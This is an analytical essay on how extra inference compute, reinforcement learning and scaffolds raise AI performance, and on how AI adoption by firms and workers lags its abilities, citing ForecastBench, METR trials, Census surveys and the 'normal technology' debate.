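Besides reasoning at greater length, a model can make several attempts at a task. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can recognise a correct attempt. With a perfect check, a model that is right with probability p on each independent attempt solves the task within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right 30% of the time would reach 83% with five attempts and 97% with ten. Without a check, the operator can take the most common answer, but this helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

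Ord finds that using a hundred times as much inference compute for longer reasoning often raises a model's score from about 20% to 80%, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in that range. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet both improved at that rate on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and several OpenAI models did so on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Some models gain less on some benchmarks, and some stop improving before they reach 80%.

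Extra computation raises scores much less near the top of the scale. François Chollet, who co-founded the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, reported in December 2024 that o3 scored 75.7% on them within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The gain was about five points for each tenfold increase in computation, though it cut the share of failures by about half. GPT-4o had scored 5%, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Part of o3's advantage may come from OpenAI having trained it on the public training puzzles.

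Newer models also gain modestly from extra inference compute. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more computation on each answer. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 Pro scores only 0.3 points above GPT-5, GPT-5.4 Pro 2.1 points above GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 Pro 3.0 points above GPT-5.5. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and even a three-point gain equals only about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate. A customer who waits for the next ordinary release may get the same improvement without paying extra for every answer.

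For some customers the extra computation is still worth the price. Suppose an insurer pays 2 cents for a quick decision on a claim, and ten times the computation, at 20 cents, would prevent five wrong decisions in every hundred. The additional cost is €18 per hundred claims, or €3.60 for each error avoided. An insurer would pay that to avoid wrongly refusing a €2,400 repair, but a company that uses AI to sort millions of advertising emails would not pay it to avoid missorting one.

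### When does cost stop the scaling?

Reinforcement learning helps models make use of longer reasoning, which raises the cost of each answer. Ord compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the model it was probably based on, the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet often called 3.6. When their answers were the same length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. Reinforcement learning added roughly 1% to the cost of training such early reasoning models, but getting their best results means paying for about 30 times as many tokens in every answer.

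Ord then works out how much reinforcement learning alone can add. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in computation for reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, half the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute. At that rate, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves the score about as much as a threefold increase in reasoning, and a 10,000-fold increase improves it about as much as a hundredfold increase in reasoning. This is consistent with o3, which OpenAI trained with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and which needs about a third as many tokens to reach the same score.

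That was very worthwhile when reinforcement learning used only a tiny part of the total training computation. The table sets the computation for pretraining at 1 and multiplies the computation for reinforcement learning by ten in each row. If Ord is right, each tenfold increase brings roughly the same improvement.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training computation | Increase over the previous row |
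|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 450% |
| 100 | 101 | 818% |

xAI's launch video for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached the third row, and Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 and then the end of cheap scaling. To match the step from one GPT generation to the next, a developer would have to increase reinforcement learning about a millionfold. For xAI, that would mean replacing every chip in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity. The millionfold figure is rough, since it combines the rule above with older estimates of how inference compute trades against pretraining, but it could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still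 be unaffordable.

The best scores on Epoch AI's index kept rising over the following year, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Better base models contributed to the rise, so it does not refute Ord. A fairer test is the period from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was still flat, as Mowshowitz observes in *Don't Worry About the Vase*. The score rose by 3.3 points in those four months, or about ten points a year, which fits Ord's prediction of another jump.

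The weaker part of Ord's argument is the assumption that developers keep using the same methods. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Ord puts the pretraining of a model like o3 at around 10^25. Yet Anthropic's index rises from 149 for o3 to 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic tests its own models under more favourable conditions than OpenAI's, but neither that nor a tenfold increase in computation at the old rates of return is likely to explain most of the 30-point difference. Better algorithms and training data probably account for most of it. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run, but he adds that computation may still be the most important resource for AI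 research, since developers need vast amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A single run therefore accounts for only part of the computation behind each advance.

Heavy reinforcement learning can also pay for itself by making answers cheaper. A developer pays for training once. If ten times as much reinforcement learning lets a model reach the same accuracy with a third of the tokens, every later answer costs a third as much. Ord notes that the leading companies already spend more on running their models than they did on training them. Doubling the training bill to cut running costs by two thirds could make sense for such a company.

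### What a scaffold does

According to Raschka, a scaffold lets a model apply the knowledge it gained in training. Its core is a program that runs a loop. The program gives the model a task, a list of tools and the results so far, and the model replies with its next action. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, until the model signals that the task is finished or the program stops the loop.

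If the claim is for a burst pipe, the model first makes a plan: confirm that the policy was in force, find the clause on water damage, compare the invoice with local prices, and calculate the payout. To look up the policy, it writes a request in a fixed format with the customer's number. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the search and returns the text. A long case can exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once, so the model saves notes in a file, such as that the policy excludes damage from slow leaks, and rereads them later. Before any payment, the scaffold checks that the payout is within the policy limit and that the items add up. If a check fails, the scaffold returns the error message and lets the model try again. After a third failure, it passes the claim to a person.

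To separate the contributions of scaffold and model, an experimenter has to run one model in several scaffolds and several models in one scaffold, with the same tasks and budget. Public leaderboards usually rank complete systems. In AI forecasting, for example, this makes it hard to tell how much of a system's performance comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

### AI forecasters against superforecasters

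ForecastBench is a continuing test in which AI systems estimate the probability of future events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and compares the systems with superforecasters. In its tournament, entrants may use tools, extra information, further training and combinations of models. The leading entry in July 2026 came from the company Cassi AI, whose system works in stages:

1. It breaks the question into smaller questions and writes search queries for them.
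2. It retrieves current information and discards what is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several models make forecasts.
4. Another model analyses their reasoning and gives the final probability.

That month, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large 41% of the time. The values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, but failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none.

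The questions are of two types. A program generates "dataset questions" from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and AI systems had already matched superforecasters on these in May. "Market questions" come from prediction platforms and more often require judgment about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, up from one shortly before.

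Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, disputes the claim. Its paper *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute uses statistical extrapolation to extend that result to new questions, and warns that the method becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions in teams, which did better than individuals in a large randomised trial. The parity is therefore with individual superforecasters under the conditions of 2024, and a good team might still be well ahead. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but Good Judgment expects it to have the same flaw if it again collects forecasts only once.

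Good Judgment also objects to the questions. One "market question" was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and another was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases help a great deal with both, and neither resembles the unfamiliar political risks that governments and companies want advice on.

The systems may also be copying the market rather than forecasting. In earlier results from ForecastBench, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Nobody has shown that Cassi's system does the same, but it searches for current information and could easily find such prices. The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system did about as well as the market, and according to its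 written explanation, its forecast for the April 2026 meeting relied heavily on market-based trackers. Copying is good enough for a customer who only wants a probability on a heavily traded question, but it doesn't work for questions that nobody trades.

Good Judgment's own counterexample is weak because it shows only a tiny lead for the superforecasters. Before the Federal Reserve cut rates in September 2025, they kept their forecast of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90%. Forecasters often measure error by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens. By that measure, a 90% forecast of the cut has an error of only 0.01. Better support comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, where professional forecasters have beaten AI systems by a large margin in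 every quarterly competition, although all the questions in those competitions are short-term.

Cassi's result is suggestive evidence at best for the value of scaffolds. Cassi ranked above xAI and Google DeepMind, which train their own frontier models, so access to a frontier model was evidently not enough to win. But the uncertainty ranges overlap. Between January and July 2026, Cassi kept much the same architecture while refining how the system gathers and organises information. Its rank does not show how much those refinements contributed and how much came from the underlying models.

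### Does the next model absorb the scaffold?

Many developers have built an elaborate scaffold, then found that the next model works as well without it. Step-by-step reasoning is the clearest example. In 2022, users got better answers by telling the model to think step by step, and programmers wrote scaffolds that split a problem into parts. Reinforcement learning then taught models such as o1 to reason this way unprompted and far better. One view is that companies should therefore keep their scaffolds simple and spend their effort elsewhere. The opposite view is that scaffolds become more valuable as models improve, because people give better models longer and more important tasks.

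A small calculation shows that both can be right. Suppose a task has many steps and fails if any step goes wrong. Suppose also that a scaffold checks each step, catches 80% of the errors and lets the model try once more.

| Success per step | Steps in the task | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (older model) | 20 | 36% | 79% |
| 99% (newer model) | 20 | 82% | 96% |
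| 99% (newer model) | 100 | 37% | 81% |

On the 20-step task, the newer model without any checks does slightly better than the older model with them. The scaffold adds 43 percentage points for the older model and only 14 for the newer one, but on a 100-step task it adds about 45 points for the newer model. Scaffolds therefore lose value as models improve, unless people also move on to longer tasks.

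The calculation assumes that checks catch the same share of a stronger model's errors, which may be too optimistic. A stronger model makes fewer obvious mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to detect. For example, checking that the items on an invoice add up does little to help an insurer whose model never gets sums wrong but occasionally misreads an exclusion clause. If the checks caught only 40% of the stronger model's errors, success on the 100-step task would be 55%, not 81%.

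Some parts of a scaffold supply information that a model cannot get from training. Training that ends in June cannot include the result of an election in November, and a model can use a customer's policy only if something fetches it. Cassi's search for current information should therefore remain useful when newer models replace today's, but its practice of having one model evaluate the reasoning of several others may not.

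## How far does the use of AI lag behind its abilities?

In December 2025 and January 2026, OpenAI said that progress would depend on how people use AI as well as on better models. In *AI for self empowerment* (2026), the company urged the world to track the "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can do and how people use it. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, set out product plans for shrinking this gap in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*. She expected whichever company turned research into useful products to lead the industry. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already expressed a similar view. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* sums up this view as the belief that AI models are more capable than the people using them.

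If that is right, there must be a good deal of useful work that existing models could do and that nobody gives them.

### Heavy users against typical ones

OpenAI tried to measure the gap in *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026). It counted the tokens models used for reasoning and called the total "thinking capabilities". Models usually reason longer about harder questions, so OpenAI treats a high count as a sign of deep use. To make users comparable, it included only ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month and all have automatic access to reasoning models and tools.

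The subscriber at the 95th percentile used 7 times as much reasoning as the median subscriber, and almost 3 times as much per message, so heavy users seem to send both more messages and harder ones. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much reasoning as the median subscriber, and more than 5 times as much per message.

Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search, although their employers had already paid for these tools.

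OpenAI also compared more than 70 countries and found that subscribers in the leading countries used three times as much reasoning per person as those in the lagging ones. Vietnam and Pakistan rank among the top users of agents and similar tools, and Osborne (2026) concludes from this in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that income alone does not drive the differences. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI for Countries, which sells and promotes AI programmes to governments.

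### What the sevenfold gap leaves out

All these figures compare users with each other, but a measure of the overhang should compare use with ability. If every subscriber used twice as much reasoning, the ratio would still be 7. It would also stay at 7 if OpenAI released a far better model and everyone kept asking the same questions, even though the overhang would have grown.

A light user may have little for the model to do. An actuary who runs pricing scenarios through ChatGPT all day might use fifty times as much reasoning as a receptionist who has it polish emails, and both might be using it as fully as their jobs allow. Also, when a newer model reaches the same answer with fewer reasoning tokens, as o3 did compared with o1, a subscriber can get more done and still appear to use AI less.

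The comparison with OpenAI's own staff is also flawed because it compares the average employee with the median subscriber. When a few people use far more than everyone else, the average is well above the median, so the multiple would be smaller than 15 if OpenAI had compared two averages. But the count also leaves out Codex, the coding agent that many OpenAI engineers mainly use, so it understates their use.

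OpenAI calls the comparison an imperfect proxy that does not capture the most the tools can do. It also warns that $20 takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so subscribers there may use the tools more intensively than the average resident would. This weakens Osborne's point about income, since a small group of committed subscribers could put Pakistan near the top even if few other people there use the tools. OpenAI still thinks its estimates are too low overall, because they leave out its most expensive subscription and the software that customers build on its models.

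OpenAI also sells the AI tools whose use it measures. The second half of the report presents the company's programmes for governments, and its January post says that AI's usefulness "will scale directly with compute power". This commercial interest may explain why OpenAI counts more reasoning as better use, but it is no reason to doubt the usage figures.

To measure the lag directly, researchers would take a sample of real tasks, establish which of them a model does well enough, and count how often workers give it those tasks. Judging which tasks a model does well enough is already difficult. OpenAI cites GDPval, its test of 1,320 specialised tasks from 44 occupations, on which GPT-5.2 matched industry experts about 70% of the time. But much newer models all fell short in Hong's test of real work at Epoch AI. The unused ability could be very large or quite small, depending on the tasks and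 the standard.

### How many firms use AI?

Adoption is easier to count. The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. According to *AI and Employment*, by the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), the share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau widened the question to cover any business function, and the measured rate jumped to about 18%, mostly because of the new wording.

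On the wider question, the rate rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tracker of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The rate stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), so at least 4.6 of the 7.3 points came after early May.

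Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well. In early 2025, around 9% planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share were using it, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In the surveys from December to May, between 20% and 23% expected to be using it six months later, a little below the October result.

Large firms use AI much more than small ones. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the bureau's six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. In February the rate for the largest firms was about 30%. Later figures may not be comparable, because since 19 October the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI. The bureau changed the name to comply with an executive order.

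Most American firms are small, so the share of firms that use AI understates the share of people who work for one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts adoption at 18% of firms between November 2025 and January 2026, but at 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Surveys of workers give higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them use it even though their employer hasn't formally adopted it.

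The highest figure, 69% of firms actively using AI, comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, can see which of its customers pay AI providers. More than half did in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms, and its index does not count free tools or AI features inside other software.

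| Who counts as a user | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function | early October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US firms with 250 or more employees | six surveys to early October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| US firms, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
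| Ramp customers paying for AI | September 2026 | more than 50% | St. Louis Fed |
| Firms in four countries, according to executives | published early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |

### What users do with it

Even among firms that have adopted AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, according to the Census working paper. The most common are sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Workers use it mainly for writing, analysing documents and finding information. Two thirds of users rely on AI only to help people with tasks, not to take tasks over.

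Individuals also make little use of AI. More than two thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed use it regularly, but average use is only 1.5 hours a week. If someone got twice as much done during 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week by using AI, their total output would rise by 1.5/40, or less than 4%. An insurer whose staff used AI this little would struggle to see the benefit in its accounts, even if the tool worked very well.

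Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* finds that workers keep about two thirds of AI outputs with at most minor edits, revise another 27% more extensively, and rework or redo 5%. Heavier editing did not consistently go with smaller reported time savings, so the amount of editing is a poor guide to how much AI helps.

### METR's trials with software developers

AI should help most with software, since models are strong at coding and programmers adopted them early. METR has run the most closely watched experiments on whether it does. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each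 one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%. The result applies to people who know a large, demanding codebase very well and who worked with models from early 2025. But it showed that developers' impressions of saving time can be badly wrong, which weakens every survey that relies on them.

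METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable because many developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, especially as METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI.

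Leaving out the tasks on which AI helps most can hide a large effect. A developer might have nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If the developer submits only the nine, the experiment will show no benefit, although AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20. METR therefore regards its estimates as a likely lower bound, and believes that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

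METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about the speed and value of their work. The two can differ, for example when a researcher uses AI to build a polished dashboard that would have taken days by hand but matters little to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. On one version of the value question, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

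These figures are probably too high. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, gave the lowest figures of any group. METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two measures. It could check public work for two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

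A third design avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, gave all participants the same task of speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

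That is a large gain from a better model alone, with no change in how workplaces were organised. But it comes from one pilot, on the easily scored tasks that suit models best. A similar experiment on wider use would give two groups the same model and train only one to use it well.

Faster individual work can also create more work for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Individual gains persisted in May 2026, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. The paper should be read with some caution because it wrongly describes the original developers' result in METR's second trial as "essentially unchanged". If the Faros data are right, a company that measures only how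 much code its developers produce will overestimate the benefit of AI.

### Productivity and revenue

Company-wide effects of AI are still hard to find. Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported that AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Tabarrok notes that in the Census survey of November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms reported no change in employment, a slightly higher share than two years earlier. The AI100 panel also found no effect in macroeconomic data.

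*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms with broader use of AI perform better commercially. But successful firms also have more money and skilled staff to adopt new technology, and the data cannot show whether broader use improves performance or better performance leads to broader use. Broader use across business functions is also associated with more job cuts, although only 2% of firms reported any.

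AI companies' revenue, by contrast, has grown quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Estrada (2026) in *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*. By July 2026, the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd (October 2026) in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Customers would hardly keep paying this much for tools they found useless. But $100 billion is only about a third of one per cent of US economic output, and many of the customers are abroad, so US statistics could easily miss even a healthy return on that spending.

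OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, and its revenue grew almost exactly in step, at roughly $10 billion per gigawatt each year. Customers evidently bought the additional output as it became available, so it seems unlikely that demand for AI has been weak. These figures are not enough to tell whether OpenAI would have sold more with more capacity, because it also uses its chips for training and research.

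### How falling prices widen use

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For some scores it has fallen much faster. The cost of answering a PhD-level science question with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate.

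Each fall in price makes AI worth using for less valuable tasks. In the earlier example, more reasoning cost €3.60 for each error it prevented, too much for sorting advertising emails. If the price falls 13-fold each year, the same improvement costs 28 cents after one year, about 2 cents after two and less than a fifth of a cent after three. A company that values a correctly sorted email at one cent would start buying in the third year, even if the best models did not improve. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar (2026) similarly expects companies to take up ideas that time, cost or a lack of expertise once held back.

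Cheaper models make much less difference where a person still checks the work. Suppose an AI agent assesses a claim for 20 cents and a handler who costs €40 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing it. The total is €6.87, and a 13-fold fall in the model's price would reduce it to €6.68, a saving of less than 3%. Falling prices therefore widen use mainly in work that AI can do unattended and in large volumes. Where a person reviews each result, a model that needs less checking saves far more than a cheaper one.

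Customers' bills do not necessarily shrink either, because many customers spend the savings on more or better work, by switching to the newest model as soon as it appears or letting agents run for longer.

### Helping customers catch up

AI companies now put much effort into adoption. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* announces a third phase for the company, after research and then products, and calls turning capability into usable tools "the bigger task". Simo's plans for 2026 included a ChatGPT that remembers a user's goals and connects to other services, a common platform for businesses to run and supervise agents, and a coding agent connected to developers' bug trackers.

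For large customers, OpenAI and Anthropic also place their own engineers inside the client's business, a practice popularized by the software company Palantir as forward-deployed engineering. At an insurer, such an engineer might sit with claims handlers for several weeks, connect an agent to the policy database, and assemble a few hundred closed claims as a test. The engineer would then adjust the scaffold until the agent handled those claims reliably, and agree with managers which new claims it could settle on its own. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argued for this kind of work in the Axios article *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year*, saying that a better model does not automate a task at once because people still have to build the software around it. But engineers are expensive, and each new client needs some of their time unless the AI company can turn what they learn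 into a standard product.

OpenAI pursues governments in a similar way, and by January 2026 it had partnerships with 11 countries. In Estonia it has put a version of ChatGPT into every secondary school, and more than 60% of teachers use it weekly to plan lessons, grade and teach. That is high for a new tool, but OpenAI doesn't compare these schools with schools outside the programme or report results for pupils. Its report also features a Dutch doctor who estimates that ChatGPT saves a third of her time, but OpenAI chose the example, and METR's first trial is a reason to distrust such estimates.

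OpenAI surveyed 9,000 workers across nearly 100 enterprises and found that those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. People whose work suits AI would use more features and save more time, so the survey does not show that other workers would save as much time if they were trained to use the same features.

Outside data from Ramp show that the share of businesses paying for OpenAI's products rose through most of 2025 and has since levelled off, while Anthropic's growth accelerated sharply in early 2026 and took it past OpenAI, according to the St. Louis Fed. OpenAI's campaign to close the overhang did not obviously raise its share of these businesses. The campaign may have led existing customers to use OpenAI's products more, which Ramp's index does not measure.

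A large client could fairly easily run a better test of on-site engineers. For example, an insurer with thirty branches could send engineers to fifteen chosen at random, leave the others with the same AI product and ordinary support, and compare settlement times, errors and costs after six months.

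## Do slow institutions or missing abilities hold back use?

An insurer may let AI summarise claims but not settle them because managers, lawyers and regulators take years to agree on a change, or because the AI isn't good enough to settle claims.

The best-known case that slow institutions hold back AI use is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel instead attributes slow adoption to what models still can't do. He thinks firms would adopt AI quickly if it could learn on the job as people do.

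### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

*AI as Normal Technology* uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed most of the economy but took decades. It starts from the observation that methods, applications and adoption advance at different speeds. A language model is a method, and a claims-handling product built on it is an application. Adoption includes both the staff's first use of the product and the later changes to the insurer's procedures. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, which have the same title, therefore split adoption in two and list a measure and some obstacles for each stage.

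| Stage | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | Experiments on how much AI helps people at work | Capable systems are not yet reliable |
| Early adoption | Surveys of users | People need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

A benchmark score is evidence about AI methods, not about how useful they are in practice. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam in 2023, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor think this mismatch is systematic because the most important professional work, such as drafting a legal filing, has no single right answer, so it is the hardest to turn into a test.

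Products need to be reliable, and developers often have to learn how to make them so through real-world use, where mistakes can have serious consequences. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because, for safety, each round of driving on real roads could be only somewhat larger than the last. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this process in each industry, and in each firm for complex tasks.

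Safety concerns slow adoption further where errors can ruin lives. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier compiled about 50 uses of software, including predicting insurance risk, that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. They think the caution is justified, and give the example of a tool from the medical software company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That made it look accurate in testing, but a hospital needs the warning before the doctor has acted. When hospitals used the tool, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

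Organisations take time to change how they work, and laws and professional rules change even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's economic effects will take decades to unfold, no matter how fast methods improve.

That conclusion holds only if better methods do little to shorten the later stages, and their own essay includes a counterexample. Building a translation application once took a team of specialists years, and language models made it almost trivial. They reply that work in which errors are serious and practice is hard to simulate has not followed this pattern. So the argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and aircraft, and weaker for the large amount of office work in which a mistake wastes an hour of someone's time.

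### What factories did with electric motors

Much of the historical support comes from the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which describes how factories electrified. When Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, a typical factory had one large steam engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The machines had to stand along the shaft, and the whole shaft turned even when only one machine was in use.

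Many factory owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with one big motor but kept the shaft and belts, and they saved little. The large gains came once owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-story buildings. Finding good layouts took experiments in many industries, and the new factories also needed different supervision, hiring and training. By David's figures, electric motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery in 1899 and about half by 1920. The productivity benefits appeared in the statistics nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station opened.

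An insurer that has AI summarise every claim but still sends each summary through the same four approvals is much like the factory owner who kept the shaft. The history shows that a useful technology can disappoint for decades while the organisations around it stay the same.

Slow organisations may not have caused the whole delay in electrification, the case Narayanan and Kapoor use to illustrate slow adoption. Electricity became much cheaper over those decades and motors improved, so an owner who held out until 1915 may have been sensibly waiting for a better product. We can't tell from the dates alone how much of the delay came from slow organisations and how much from technology that was still improving.

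The comparison may also overstate how long AI will take. Factory owners would have wasted money by scrapping sound buildings and working steam engines, but an insurer's staff already have computers, and its managers can drop an approval step without rebuilding anything. An AI agent can also write some of the software that connects it to the insurer's policy database, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign a factory. On the other hand, an insurer may need a regulator's permission to change how it works, which a nineteenth-century factory owner did not need to rearrange the machines.

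### Do the most eager users set the pace?

The best-known reply comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool must hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the tool to its records and train its doctors, but a doctor can check a treatment plan with ChatGPT without any of that. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Because a language model takes instructions in ordinary English, a lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal, often without the firm's approval.

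AI Futures Project also rejects the lesson from self-driving cars. It argues that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars took two decades because of how much data the AI needed, and nothing prevents future systems from needing less. Slow adoption by hospitals would also matter little to its scenario, because the adopters it considers most important are AI companies, followed by governments and armed forces.

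Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after reasoning models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used a reasoning model on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

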